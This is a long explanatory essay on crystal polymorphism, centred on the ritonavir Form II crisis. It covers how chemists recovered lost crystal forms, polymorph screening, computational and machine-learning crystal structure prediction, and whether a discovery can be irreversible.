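If seeds will be present, the usual approach is kinetic crystallisation, which uses conditions that favour the fastest-growing form over the most stable one. Bernstein had used it on the dichloro relative of his lost compound. Over a few weeks, the dichloro compound's metastable form had become steadily harder to obtain as crystals of the other form accumulated in the laboratory. To get it back, his group dissolved as much of the compound as possible in boiling ethanol and immediately put the solution in a closed vessel with fresh calcium chloride, a drying agent. The solution cooled quickly and became highly supersaturated, with little exposure to the laboratory's air. This worked fairly consistently, but the crystals still changed into the other form later.

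Another approach is to add a large number of seeds of the old form. According to Byrn, generic drug companies learned to make ranitidine Form 1 reproducibly this way, and he admitted he would not have believed it beforehand. Ranitidine was a relatively easy case, because its two forms have similar solubilities.

Adding a large quantity of seeds of the old form provides so much crystal surface that nearly all the dissolved drug can crystallize in that form before a few stray seeds of the new form have grown much. The seeds cannot protect the old form forever, so the chemist then filters off the crystals before they have time to convert.

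Abbott's chemists considered adding as much as 50% seed, but this would have halved the output of each batch. Instead, Chemburkar and colleagues found a way to get the same effect with far less. Chemists often crystallise a drug by adding an antisolvent, a liquid in which it barely dissolves, to a solution of the drug. Abbott's chemists reversed the order and added the solution to the antisolvent:

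1. Boil 1 kilogram of ritonavir in 4 litres of ethyl acetate until all the solid has dissolved.
2. In a second vessel, stir 5 grams of Form I seeds into 4 litres of heptanes, the antisolvent, at room temperature.
3. Pass the hot solution slowly through a 0.2-micrometre filter into the second vessel, over at least two hours. Going slower at the start improves the odds.
4. Let the mixture cool to room temperature, stir it for at least three hours, then filter off the crystals, wash them with heptanes and dry them.

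The boiling dissolves any Form II in the starting material. The filter should catch dust and larger undissolved crystals, but the smallest seeds could pass through.

The seeds make up only 0.5% of the batch, but all of them are in the vessel when the first drops of solution arrive. At a steady rate over two hours, the first 10 grams of ritonavir are added in 72 seconds. The 5 grams of seed then equal 50% of the drug added so far, a level that would have halved the output in an ordinary process. Since ritonavir barely dissolves in heptanes, most of those 10 grams crystallise, and the new Form I crystals seed the next portion. Halfway through, the vessel holds roughly 500 grams of Form I to seed the next 10 grams. The start is the riskiest stage because the vessel then holds the least Form I, which explains the advice to begin slowly.

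Chemburkar and colleagues report that this consistently gave Form I, even in areas contaminated with Form II and even when the starting material was entirely Form II. This seems to conflict with their remark that any contamination with Form II always gives Form II, but the remark presumably applies to ordinary crystallisations, where Form II seeds can grow for hours while plenty of drug is still dissolved.

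The choice of solvent also gave the chemists more time. They stirred Form I containing 1% Form II in different solvent mixtures at room temperature for 21 hours. The table shows their results alongside the solubilities they measured at 25 °C.

| Ethyl acetate to heptanes | After 21 hours | Form I solubility (mg/mL) | Form II solubility (mg/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | Over 90% Form II | 4.43 | 1.85 |
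| 1:1 | About half of each | Not measured | 0.66 |
| 1:2 | Mostly Form I | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Heptanes only | Mostly Form I | Not reported | Not reported |

Going from the 2:1 mixture to the 1:2 mixture cuts the solubility of Form I about thirteenfold, which leaves far fewer dissolved molecules available to join Form II crystals. It also lowers the supersaturation with respect to Form II from about 2.4 to 1.6. Form II is still more stable in every mixture, but the conversion becomes slow enough for a chemist to isolate Form I before it converts.

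The reverse-addition recipe ends with equal volumes of the two liquids. In a test of that mixture, about half the material converted in 21 hours. The test used a third more solvent than normal, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that three hours of stirring is reasonably safe and leaving a contaminated batch overnight is not.

Abbott used a different process in the factory. Operators boiled the ethyl acetate solution for at least an hour, added heptanes while it was boiling, and kept it boiling for at least two more hours. They then cooled it to 45 °C, added Form I seeds, stirred it for at least three hours, cooled it slowly to 22 °C and filtered it. The long boiling cleans one vessel for one batch, which is much easier than cleaning a building.

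The resulting drug contained less than 3% Form II. That was good enough for bulk manufacture, but one part per million had been enough to seed a solution. Chemburkar and colleagues feared that some Form II in the bulk drug would not dissolve and would later make the medicine crystallise. So recovering Form I did not make the old capsule safe to sell again. It mainly helped manufacturing, since Form I was easier to purify and dissolved much faster when Abbott made the capsule filling.

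Abbott also developed a process that produced only Form II, using Form II seeds and a final 12 hours of stirring. Its chemists could now choose which form to make, less than two years after losing control of both.

### Other routes to an old form

Some chemists have made the compound again from scratch instead of recrystallising the contaminated solid. The compound *p*′-methylchalcone once had 13 reported forms, but when seeds of its most stable form are in a laboratory, ordinary recrystallisation gives almost nothing else. Bernstein and colleagues therefore synthesised it in three solvents at three temperatures, let it crystallise straight from the reaction mixture, and obtained five unstable forms. The Oxford chemists who recovered ranitidine Form 1 had also started with newly made molecules.

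Ritonavir's Form I can be made indirectly. A later screen of about 2,000 crystallisations produced a crystal containing both ritonavir and formamide, a solvent. Washing turns this crystal into a hydrate and then into Form I.

A different molecule can also act as a template, as it did for progesterone, a steroid hormone with a metastable Form II. Bučar and colleagues describe how attempts to make Form II began to fail during a study of progesterone's possible crystal structures. When the chemists added pregnenolone, a structurally similar steroid, Form II crystallised again, along with a cocrystal of the two steroids. The recovered Form II lasted from a few hours to two or three months.

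The University of Innsbruck had a sample of Form II that had not changed in more than 50 years. It contained impurities that were absent from the university's sample of Form I, and these may have helped to preserve it. The chemists hoped to add the same impurities to modern progesterone, which is much purer, but the mixture of impurities was too complicated to work out.

The archived sample shows that Form II can last for decades, but it did not reveal how to make it. It also raises some doubt about why Form II became hard to make. If impurities in the old material helped it form, cleaner starting material could be the reason, and cleaning the lab would not bring it back.

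### Grinding ritonavir back to Form I

All the methods so far are meant to keep Form II from growing, but they leave it as the more stable form. In *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024) made Form II the less stable form.

They put 200 milligrams of ritonavir in a small steel jar with steel balls and 50 microlitres of liquid, about a drop, and shook it 30 times a second. With isopropanol, Form I turned completely into Form II in about 15 minutes. With water, Form II turned completely back into Form I in about 150 minutes. They could repeat the cycle in the same jar, so Form I came back even where Form II had just been. Chemistry World mistakenly gave the recovery time as 15 minutes, which is the time for the opposite conversion.

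The explanation depends on crystal size. Milling breaks crystals up, while the liquid lets the smallest ones dissolve and larger ones grow. The two processes eventually balance when the crystals are some tens of nanometres across, or larger if the liquid dissolves more of the drug. In crystals this small, a large share of the molecules are at the surface, where they have fewer neighbours.

Molecules at a crystal's surface lose some of their hydrogen bonds. This matters more for Form II, which relies on those bonds to offset the strained shape of its molecules. Sacchi and colleagues put the strain at about 30 kJ/mol, and molecules at the surface keep it. In their calculations, Form II was about 5 kJ/mol more stable in large crystals, but Form I could become the more stable form in small needles. Form II remained more stable in small blocks, so shape matters as well as size.

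The 30 kJ/mol figure is well above the 11 kJ/mol calculated from the 99 to 1 ratio of shapes in Abbott's solutions. Either the rare shape in those solutions was a different one, or the solvent made the strained shape easier to adopt.

The size explanation fits the direction of the results better than it fits the measured sizes. In the calculations, the reversal was most likely at around 40 nanometres and very unlikely at 100, but the measured crystals averaged about 69 nanometres for Form I and 83 for Form II. The model ignores how molecules rearrange at a surface and the extra energy of crystal edges, so it may put the crossover at too small a size. Sacchi and colleagues also argue that the final mixture should not depend on the starting form, but they tested the effect of the amount of liquid only when starting from Form I. They showed Form II turning back into Form I only with water.

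They suggest that milling might have limited or even avoided Abbott's financial losses, but this seems doubtful. Abbott needed bulk drug by the kilogram, and it found a way to make Form I without a mill. The capsule would still have held a solution in which a single seed of Form II could grow. Milled Form I would also have had to contain no more than about one part per million of Form II, far below what the study's X-ray method can detect.

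Form I is now an ordinary laboratory chemical, which Sacchi and colleagues bought from a commercial supplier and used without further purification. But it may not always keep well. *Processes for the Preparation of Stable Polymorphic Form I of Ritonavir* (2008), a patent application, states that Form I made by earlier processes tends to turn into Form II in storage. The applicants were promoting their own process, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of the others.

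### Living with Form II

Abbott's staff first tried to eliminate Form II. Then, Lichter said, they accepted that they couldn't and began working out "how to live in a Form II world". By October 1998 they were running one programme to make bulk drug that was nearly all Form I and another to make medicines that would work with either form or any mixture of the two. If the second succeeded, Abbott could sell capsules again even if the first failed.

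The new product was a soft capsule that Abbott had already developed and was close to getting approved when Form II appeared. It was to come in two strengths, the stronger of which would have let patients take fewer capsules a day. Lichter described the changes needed as minor and said the filling had to handle the worst case, a batch made entirely of Form II.

Designing the filling for the worst case, Form II's low solubility, also solves the seed problem. If the filling can dissolve the whole dose even as Form II, it is not supersaturated with respect to that form. A stray seed then dissolves instead of growing, so the factory no longer has to be free of Form II.

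Abbott still had to satisfy regulators. Sun explained that the company had to show, in a short study of healthy volunteers, that the body absorbed the same amount of drug from the capsule as from the liquid, and that the capsule stayed stable in storage. It did not need a new programme of clinical trials. He expected the stability data alone to take at least a few months.

Abbott applied to the European regulator in January 1999 and had applied to the FDA by the end of March (Abbott, 1999). The FDA granted approval on 29 June, a year after the first confirmed batch failure (*Drug Approvals for June 1999*, 1999). In a second news release, Abbott (1999) told pharmacies to refrigerate the capsules and recommended that patients refrigerate them too, unless they used them within 30 days and kept them below 77 °F (25 °C). Abbott had just told patients not to refrigerate the liquid, so the new filling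 evidently withstood cold better. In 2010 the FDA approved a tablet that needs no refrigeration (Abbott, *FDA Approves Norvir Tablets*).

Glaxo had adapted to ranitidine Form 2 much more easily. Byrn said that a study found the two forms equivalent in the body, partly because the drug is highly soluble in water. Glaxo could therefore switch to the new form. A laboratory can measure solubility as soon as it has a pure sample, so a company can find out early how much trouble a new form is likely to cause.

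An earlier measurement might have saved Abbott some of the millions it spent on the plant in Puerto Rico. Lichter conceded that the search for a clean production line had been ineffective, but said Abbott had to try it before putting all its effort into the soft capsule. His argument is fair for the first few weeks, when nobody knew what Form II was, but less convincing after that, because a capsule that tolerated Form II would have been useful whether or not the cleaning succeeded.

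### What a recovery plan needed

To recover from losing a crystal form, a company needs a test for the new form, clean samples of the old one, another product that patients can take, and time. Abbott had some of these in 1998, partly by luck.

At first, Abbott had no adequate test for traces of Form II. The dissolution test was slow and worked only on finished capsules. Once the chemists had crystals of Form II, they could tell them from Form I by X-ray diffraction or under a microscope, but finding a trace in a tank or a drum of bulk drug was much harder. So Abbott could not tell whether a rebuilt line was clean until it had made capsules on it. Its chemists later developed a sensitive test for seed crystals.

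Abbott probably had clean Form I, since the investigators used some as starting material when they searched again for Form II. But a jar of Form I is useful as seed only if someone can show that it contains no Form II, and opening it in a contaminated laboratory could spoil it. Nielsen and Borka's remedy required them to discard every sample. A company that might want to try the same thing would do well to keep some of the old form sealed in another building.

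Abbott's great advantage was having an alternative product, a liquid. Robert Dintruff, a marketing manager at Abbott, acknowledged that some patients could have faced a life-threatening problem without it. Besides its taste, the liquid had the drawback of a shelf life of only six months under its new label. Abbott was also lucky that its soft capsule was nearly finished. It had developed neither product as insurance against a new crystal form.

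Abbott had little time before the capsules ran out, and the 25-day rule used up most of the first month. It stretched the remaining stock by moving capsules between countries and rationing wholesalers according to their past purchases, regardless of what they ordered. The liquid then gave Abbott the year it needed to finish the new capsule. In March 2000, eight months after the new capsules reached pharmacies, Abbott's chemists submitted their paper on how to make Form I reliably.

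## Looking for the stable form before it appears

Abbott's chemists looked for other crystal forms of ritonavir before launch but missed the more stable one that appeared later. Drug companies now put much more effort into deliberately producing a drug's most stable form, even though the first crystal of it may make the old form hard to obtain. They do this because finding the stable form after launch is more expensive. During development, a company can choose to sell that form or redesign the medicine to tolerate it. After launch, it may need the same redesign plus a recall and another way to supply patients. *Salts and Polymorph Screens for Bedaquiline* (2021) points out that the most stable form is also the least likely to change during scale-up, manufacture or storage.

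### Searching by experiment

A polymorph screen is a planned series of crystallisations under different conditions. Chemists dissolve the drug in many solvents, then cool the solutions, let them evaporate or add an antisolvent, quickly in some runs and slowly in others. Only a few hundred milligrams of the drug may exist at this stage, so the experiments are often tiny. European Pharmaceutical Review reports that one automated screen of a candidate drug that blocks the hormone angiotensin II found evidence of 18 crystalline forms, twice as many as a manual screen.

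More intensive screening generally finds more forms. *Facts and fictions about polymorphism* (Cruz-Cabeza, Reutzel-Edens and Bernstein, 2015) compiled 229 screens by the drug companies Roche and Eli Lilly. Among compounds that crystallised on their own, 53% at Roche and 66% at Lilly had more than one form. The figure was 37% in the Cambridge Structural Database, the standard collection of published crystal structures, many of which chemists had determined only to check which molecule they had made. Design, time or supply of material had usually limited the companies' screens, and Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues think intensive screening could raise the share to three in four.

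Screening cannot prove that the most stable form has been found. If 2,000 identical crystallisations all fail to give a form, its chance of appearing in any one of them is probably below 0.15%, at 95% confidence. But 2,000 one-millilitre samples contain only two litres of solution, while a 1,000-litre factory vessel holds 500 times as much. If nuclei form at random throughout the liquid, a new form is as likely to appear in that vessel in an hour as in 500 such screens lasting an hour each. Real screens sensibly vary the conditions instead of repeating one experiment, but they cannot cover every possible condition.

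Even after many years, chemists can't be sure they have found every form of a compound. They identified benzamide as the first polymorphic organic compound in 1832 and found another form of it in 2005. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), which reviews 20 organic molecules, concludes that chemists keep finding new forms through better screening and luck, which makes a complete list difficult to produce.

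### Ritonavir's other forms

*Elucidation of crystal form diversity of the HIV protease inhibitor ritonavir* (Morissette, Soukasene and colleagues, 2003) describes the screen of about 2,000 crystallisations that gave the indirect route to Form I. The screen produced both known forms and three new ones: a metastable polymorph, a hydrate and a formamide solvate.

Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, take this as confirmation that a large enough screen can produce Form II through the number of attempts alone. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because by 2003 Form II had existed for nearly five years and seeds of it could have been in the laboratory or the starting material. The seed-free search that Byrn described had failed in 1998, although it may have been much smaller.

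The numbering of the later forms is confusing. Morissette and colleagues called the formamide solvate Form III and the new polymorph Form IV. In 2014 Kawakami and colleagues melted ritonavir, kept it at 60 °C for several days and thought the resulting crystals were Form IV. In *Ritonavir Form III* (2023), Parent, Smith and colleagues compared the X-ray patterns and showed that the crystals were a different polymorph. Yao and colleagues at AbbVie, which inherited Abbott's drug business, had meanwhile found the same polymorph and named it Form III, reusing the solvate's label.

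The table uses the current names. Its energy figures come from Iuzzolino and colleagues, who calculated some and took others from solubility measurements.

| Crystal | First reported | Type | How much less stable than Form II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form I | Before launch | Polymorph | 2 to 3 kJ/mol measured, 1.6 calculated |
| Form II | 1998 | Polymorph | – |
| Form III | 2014, as "Form IV"; recognised in 2022 | Polymorph | About 8 kJ/mol measured, 15.4 calculated |
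| Form IV | 2003 | Polymorph | 13.1 kJ/mol calculated |
| Formamide solvate | 2003, as "Form III" | Solvate | Different composition |
| Hydrate | 2003 | Hydrate | Different composition |

Neither Form III nor Form IV is more stable than Form II. For Form IV, which chemists have known about since 2003, the evidence comes from two recent papers. Iuzzolino and colleagues published its crystal structure in December 2025, and Parent, Smit and colleagues published theirs a month later in *Crystal Structure of Ritonavir Form IV and Thermodynamic Relationships between Ritonavir Polymorphs* (2026). Both groups used electron diffraction, which works on crystals too small for ordinary X-ray methods, and both found Form II to be the most stable of the four polymorphs.

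Form IV has also been hard to make. When Iuzzolino and colleagues followed the published conditions precisely, they got only Form I or Form II. They eventually made Form IV in capillary tubes, mixed with Form I.

Form III shows that the kind of experiment can matter more than the number of experiments. The 2003 screen missed it, yet Parent and colleagues can make it in a day by melting ritonavir at about 125 to 128 °C and holding it at 80 °C for 23 hours. Li and colleagues found it by accident while trying to crystallise Form II from the melt (*Ritonavir Form III: An unexpected discovery*, 2022). They also got Form II at higher temperatures, and got only Form II when they mixed in 30% or 50% polyethylene glycol, a polymer.

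Abbott could perhaps have found Form II in the early 1990s with a hot plate and some polymer, but these experiments don't establish that, because the groups ran them after Form II had already appeared. Parent and colleagues started with Form II, and one of their small samples still contained some after a minute at 127 °C and 20 hours at 80 °C. Those crystals could have nucleated anew or grown from a seed that survived the melting.

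### Searching by computer

Crystal structure prediction means computing which crystal structures a molecule could form and ranking them by energy. The details vary, but a typical search has these steps:

1. Build the molecule in three dimensions, including the different shapes it can take as its bonds rotate.
2. Generate candidate packings. There are 230 space groups, the symmetry patterns a crystal can have. For each one it covers, the program places molecules in a repeating cell and tries many cell sizes, positions and orientations. As *Can Machine Learning Predict the Space Group Preference of Organic Molecules?* (2026) explains, it then adjusts each packing to a nearby low-energy arrangement and removes duplicates.
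3. Rank the candidates roughly with a force field, a set of simple formulas for the forces between atoms. There are often millions of candidates, and about a thousand go forward.
4. Rank those again by quantum mechanics, usually density functional theory (DFT), which estimates energy from the distribution of electrons. This typically takes hours per crystal.
5. Add the effect of temperature, mainly by calculating how the molecules vibrate. This can take days.
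6. Compare the results with the known forms by overlaying clusters of molecules. If a known form is at the bottom of the ranking, the calculation gives no sign of a more stable one. If an unfamiliar structure lies below it, a more stable form may be waiting.

The lowest-energy structures are hard to rank because their energies are so close. Shi, Herman and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient first-principles modeling of complex molecular crystals at sub-chemical accuracy* that more than half of the polymorph pairs in earlier work differ by less than 2 kJ/mol. At room temperature, 2 kJ/mol corresponds to a solubility ratio of only about 2.2. A useful ranking therefore needs errors below about 1 kJ/mol, which DFT often doesn't achieve.

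ROY, a compound named after its red, orange and yellow crystals, is a notorious example of how calculations can misrank polymorphs. It has 14 known polymorphs, and a yellow one is the most stable, but one well-regarded density functional theory (DFT) method puts that form more than 5 kJ/mol above the lowest-energy structure. Shi and colleagues use a more accurate quantum method and match experiment to within 1 kJ/mol for competing forms of ROY, rotigotine and the cancer drug axitinib. Their method takes about 4,800 processor-core hours per crystal on a standard set of small molecules, compared with about 200,000 for an earlier method of similar accuracy. This makes it practical for a few shortlisted structures but not for a thousand candidates.

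### Would a prediction have warned Abbott?

Iuzzolino and colleagues ran a computational search that nobody could have run for Abbott in the 1990s. They generated candidate crystal structures of ritonavir in 21 space groups, with one independent molecule in each, and ranked the best by free energy at 300 K. Form II ranked as the most stable, 1.62 kJ/mol below Form I. That difference implies that Form II is about half as soluble, which would have been enough to make a nearly saturated capsule solution crystallise.

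The researchers conclude that the disaster was predictable, but their error estimates suggest a more modest claim. The most stable structure that nobody has yet made lies 3.89 kJ/mol above Form I, and they put the chance that it is actually more stable than Form I at about 2%. If errors are normally distributed, this implies a standard error of about 1.9 kJ/mol. If the same error applies to the 1.62 kJ/mol gap between Forms I and II, there is about an 80% chance that Form II is the more stable. That would have been ample reason to act, though a manager could still have disputed it.

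Hindsight also helped Iuzzolino and colleagues. The molecules in Form II have a strained shape, and they acknowledge that a search may discard such structures in an early round, but they knew that this one had to be kept. Because ritonavir is so large and flexible, they limited the search to crystals with one independent molecule, whereas industrial searches usually try two. Form III has four, so the search could not have found it. Form III happens to be unstable, but for some other compounds the most stable crystal has several independent molecules.

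For the same reason, a prediction can't prove that no form is more stable than Form II. Iuzzolino and colleagues put the chance that their best structure not yet observed is more stable than Form II at about 0.2%, but that estimate covers only the range of possible structures they searched.

### Why a ranking has no dates in it

The stability ranking compares finished crystals and leaves out the barrier to forming the first nucleus. In the worked example at the start, lowering form B's surface energy by a quarter made B nucleate about eight trillion times faster, but it would not have changed the ranking.

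Chemists can sometimes tell that a form will be slow to appear. Form II has a rare molecular shape and unusually complete hydrogen bonding, a combination that Iuzzolino and colleagues say can indicate a high kinetic barrier. But they describe the ability to model nucleation and growth as poor, and chemists can't tell from these features when a predicted form will appear, or whether it will appear at all.

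### How many drugs have an unseen stable form

The best-known estimate comes from Neumann and van de Streek (2018), in *How many ritonavir cases are there still out there?* They analysed commercial crystal structure predictions for 41 pharmaceutical compounds and concluded that 15 to 45% of the small-molecule drugs then on the market had a more stable form that no one had observed because some kinetic obstacle hindered its formation.

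In a sample of 41, that range corresponds to between 6 and 18 compounds. If the true share were 30%, samples of 41 would usually give anything from about 16 to 44% by chance alone. Extending the result to all marketed drugs also assumes that the 41 were typical. Companies had paid for these predictions, and they may have been more willing to pay when a compound was already behaving oddly.

Errors in the energies probably raise the estimate. If the known form is the most stable but has several rivals within 1 or 2 kJ/mol, an error of that size can easily make one of them appear more stable. An incomplete search lowers the estimate by missing stable forms. Neumann and van de Streek call their analysis thorough and critical, so they may have allowed for some of this, but the figure is still an estimate made with 2018 methods.

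It also doesn't predict how many drugs will fail, because the hidden form may never nucleate. Even if it does, the drug may be soluble enough that nobody notices, as with ranitidine.

### Faster predictions with machine learning

Two recent lines of work aim to speed up the steps that take the most computation. One replaces DFT in the ranking with a model trained to imitate it. Midgley, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained such a model on about 100 million calculations that included no crystals, then on 50,000 calculations of crystals. They expect such models to speed up the calculations by up to four orders of magnitude, enough to cut an hour-long calculation to less than half a second.

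The other replaces random guessing in the generation step. In *Packora*, Kim, Seong and Ahn (2026) trained a generative model on about 913,000 entries from the Cambridge Structural Database so that it proposes packings resembling real ones. In the tests, it made 1,000 candidates for each known crystal structure, which a separate machine-learned energy model then ranked. A recent random search made 53,000 to 300,000 candidates per compound.

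| Study | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Midgley and colleagues | 19 compounds from AstraZeneca | Average rank of the known form 2.1 (DFT: 3.7) |
| Midgley and colleagues | 28 compounds from past prediction contests | Average rank 3.0 (DFT: 3.3) |
| Kim and colleagues | 26 compounds with one known form each | Found 19, ranked 13 of them first |
| Kim and colleagues | 29 known structures of 8 compounds | Found 21 |

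The comparison with DFT is slightly biased in the new model's favor, because Midgley and colleagues included the effect of temperature in its ranking but not in DFT's. Without that effect, the two were about equal on the AstraZeneca compounds and DFT was slightly better on the others. Still, a fast model is useful largely because it makes the temperature calculation practical.

These averages also give little information about whether the model ranks a drug's known forms in the right order, because Midgley and colleagues counted only whichever form ranked best. They tested the order separately on five compounds at different temperatures, with mixed results. For a salt of the heart drug mexiletine, the model correctly predicted the sequence of three stable forms as the temperature rises, but it predicted that the middle one would be stable from about 220 to 550 K, when the real range is 421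 to 440 K. For sulfathiazole, it predicted the wrong most stable form at both low and high temperatures.

Kim and colleagues' larger model took 10.2 hours on eight graphics processors to refine every candidate for the 26 compounds. That is about three processor-hours per compound, or perhaps ten dollars at current rental prices, not counting training or the generation of the candidates. But 7 of the 26 known forms never appeared among the candidates, so a company that relied on this model alone could miss the form it was worried about.

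For two reasons, the tests make the real task look easier than it is. Kim and colleagues told the model how many formula units each repeating cell contained, which nobody knows in advance for an unseen form. The model was also trained on crystals that chemists had already grown. If forms that are slow to nucleate tend to pack in unusual ways, the model could be worst at proposing those forms.

### From a prediction to a first seed

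A predicted crystal is a file of atomic coordinates, so it has no surface for molecules to join and cannot contaminate a factory. The risk of displacement starts when somebody makes a real crystal, which a good prediction makes easier.

The caffeine and benzoic acid cocrystal went from calculation to real crystal in this way, and drug companies use predictions similarly. One of Midgley and colleagues' five test compounds came from a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, who used computational screening and targeted crystallisation to discover the most stable form of a drug candidate. Finding that form during development is ideal because the company can choose it before anyone depends on another.

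A drug already on the market is a harder case. If a prediction suggests that the form on sale is metastable, the only conclusive check is to make the more stable form, but success would create the seed that the company fears. Not making it doesn't guarantee safety, because the form could still nucleate on its own or a competitor could try to make it.

As predicting crystal forms takes less computing, more people will have a reason to try making them. *Exploring celecoxib polymorph landscape using AIMNet2 machine learning interatomic potential* (2026) predicts two unreported crystal structures of celecoxib, a widely used painkiller, within 4 kJ/mol of its most stable known form. It says that computation alone cannot show that they exist, and suggests targeted experiments to look for them, partly because they might be more soluble or more flexible. Chemists might also want to test the prediction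 or patent a new form.

As a made-up example, suppose that predictions for 1,000 marketed drugs flag 300 as having a more stable unseen form, and that 1% of those forms, or three, would have appeared by themselves over the next decade. If chemists try to make all 300 and succeed with half, they create 150 new forms. Most would probably stay in a few laboratories and harm nobody, but if more than 2% of them reached the factories that make the drugs, creating the new forms would have caused more trouble than waiting.

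A predicted crystal form can be useful even if nobody has made it. A company can use the form's calculated energy to make a rough estimate of its solubility, and then work out whether a medicine would stay dissolved, or still release enough drug, if that form appeared. For ritonavir, this calculation would have shown that the capsule was unsafe before anyone had seen Form II. Researchers can also calculate an X-ray pattern from a predicted structure. Iuzzolino and colleagues used one to help identify Form IV from a pattern in an old patent. A quality-control laboratory could use such a pattern to recognise the new form in its first bad batch, which Abbott could not do in 1998.

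If the calculation shows that the medicine would still work if the new form appeared, there is little need to make it. If not, the company can start on a new formulation and store sealed samples of the current form before anyone tries to make the new one. The company would then be wise to make the predicted crystal in a building from which no staff, equipment or samples go to the factory. A regulator may not accept a rough estimate of solubility, so someone will probably have to make the crystal eventually anyway.

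## What it means for a discovery to be irreversible

A company that makes the first crystal of a predicted form may be unable to undo it. Whether a discovery is irreversible depends on what someone wants back, where, by when and at what cost. In 1998 the people closest to ritonavir thought they had lost Form I for good, and they were wrong. But the old capsule never returned, and patients could not make up the doses they had missed.

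### Four claims of different strength

People who call the loss of a crystal form irreversible could be making any of these claims.

| Claim | Cases that support it |
|---|---|
| The old procedure no longer works in the laboratory that used it | Bernstein's benzylideneaniline derivative; benzocaine with picric acid |
| The old procedure fails at every site the new form has reached | DMP 543; ritonavir in 1998; ranitidine, very nearly |
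| Recovery is possible, but too slow or costly to prevent the harm | Ritonavir capsules; rotigotine patches in the United States |
| Recovery is impossible in principle | None |

The loss is fairly mild when a procedure stops working in only one laboratory. Bernstein's group recovered by moving, and the benzocaine chemists by cleaning. It is worse when the procedure fails at every exposed site, because those may be the only sites a company has. The procedure can still work at unexposed sites, though, as the chemists in Oxford showed by making ranitidine Form 1.

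DuPont never recovered Form A of DMP 543, but that is weak evidence that nobody could, since the company preferred the new form and had little reason to keep trying.

Whether recovery comes too late depends on the harm. Abbott eventually had both Form I and a working capsule, but by then patients had been taking the liquid for about a year. Rotigotine patches were missing from the American market for much longer, until 2012. Nobody has shown that the older form of rotigotine became hard to make, so a product can be off the market for years without any polymorph disappearing.

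No case supports the claim that a lost form is impossible to recover in principle. Bučar and colleagues write that such a form has not gone to the "crystal form cemetery", and no physical law rules out recovering it. Chemists call the change from Form I to Form II irreversible in a narrower sense, because it lowers the free energy and does not reverse by itself. The free energy difference is only 2 to 2.5 kJ/mol, so the minimum work needed to turn a kilogram of Form II into Form I is about 3 kilojoules, which an electric kettle uses in under two seconds. Abbott spent millions because it could not keep out seed crystals of Form II, and the energy required was almost irrelevant.

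### A thing, the knowledge of it, and its spread

People use "discovery" to mean that a thing comes into existence, that people learn of it, or that the thing or the knowledge spreads. These three events need not happen together. Paroxetine hemihydrate existed at Harlow in December 1984, but nobody noticed it until after March 1985. Chemists calculated the structure of the cocrystal of caffeine and benzoic acid before anyone managed to grow it.

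Form II of ritonavir caused damage because it formed and spread. Nobody at Abbott chose to use it, and at first nobody there knew what it was. Learning about Form II was mostly useful, because chemists could then test for it and design a capsule that tolerated it. Its structure has been in the scientific literature for years, and publishing it has not contaminated any factory.

Dangerous knowledge, by contrast, usually does harm only when someone acts on it. A bomb design in a library does nothing until somebody decides to build the bomb, finds the materials and succeeds. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) lists some exceptions, which can hurt people merely by reaching them, such as a disappointing truth or the ending of a film. But the knowledge that people most want to take back, such as how to make a weapon, needs someone to act on it.

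Getting rid of a thing is also different from getting rid of the knowledge of it. Eliminating a crystal form requires destroying every particle of it. That may be impractical, but a dissolved crystal leaves no trace of its structure in the solution. Someone who burns a document can't be sure that no other copy exists, and its readers may remember what it said. But a document can also survive long after the last person willing and able to use it has died.

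Knowing that a crystal form exists is not always enough to make it again. Abbott's investigators knew about Form II but could not produce it where no seed crystals were present. If every crystal of it had vanished in 1998, chemists might have needed years to get it back, even with a full description of it.

Some things are dangerous in both ways. A virus spreads without anybody's consent, and its genetic sequence can outlast the last sample.

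### Ice-nine

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle* (1963), a physicist invents ice-nine, a form of ice that melts only at 114.4 °F (45.8 °C). Liquid water that touches it freezes into more ice-nine. Eventually a frozen corpse falls into the sea, and the world's water freezes almost at once. (There is a real ice IX, but it forms only at low temperature and high pressure and is harmless.)

Ice-nine meets all four conditions for displacement. Real polymorphs can also meet them inside a vessel, but they have no continuous medium to spread through outside it. Vonnegut's sea is one connected body of liquid, all of it unstable with respect to ice-nine, so a seed that lands anywhere in it can reach the rest without a carrier. Ritonavir was in separate drums, tanks and capsules. A seed of Form II cannot multiply in the air between these containers, so somebody or something had to carry it from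 one to another.

Even ice-nine should have spread more slowly than it does in the novel, because freezing releases heat. If ice-nine released as much heat as ordinary ice does when it forms, only about half of a body of water at 4 °C could freeze before the mixture warmed to 45.8 °C. The rest would still freeze, but only as fast as the heat escaped.

One common argument that such a substance can't exist is that it would already have formed by chance, and nobody would be here to ask about it. The physicist Nielsen (2023) argues in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that this reasoning has some force but a serious weakness. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a tiny fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could search deliberately for the dangerous arrangements.

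A rough calculation with nucleation theory supports Nielsen. The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres of water and have existed for about four billion years. If there are 10⁴⁰ attempts to form a nucleus per cubic metre per second, a plausible figure for a liquid, there have been about 10⁷⁵ attempts in total. These would probably have produced ice-nine if the barrier to forming it were below about 170 kT, but not if it were much higher. In the worked example at the start, the barrier to forming form B was 178 kT once form A had crystallised. A chemist with a suitable template might get around a barrier like that, as the caffeine chemists did with their fluorinated seeds. The survival of the oceans is therefore weaker evidence against ice-nine than it looks, but the calculation does not make ice-nine likely, and Nielsen does not think it is.

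Nielsen also imagines a planet where a continuous medium does exist. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants might never have seen a flame. But a strong spark and a little oxygen could set the sand alight, and magnesium burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, so the fire would spread wherever there was sand. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they had learned a good deal of chemistry.

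### Whether people can uninvent something

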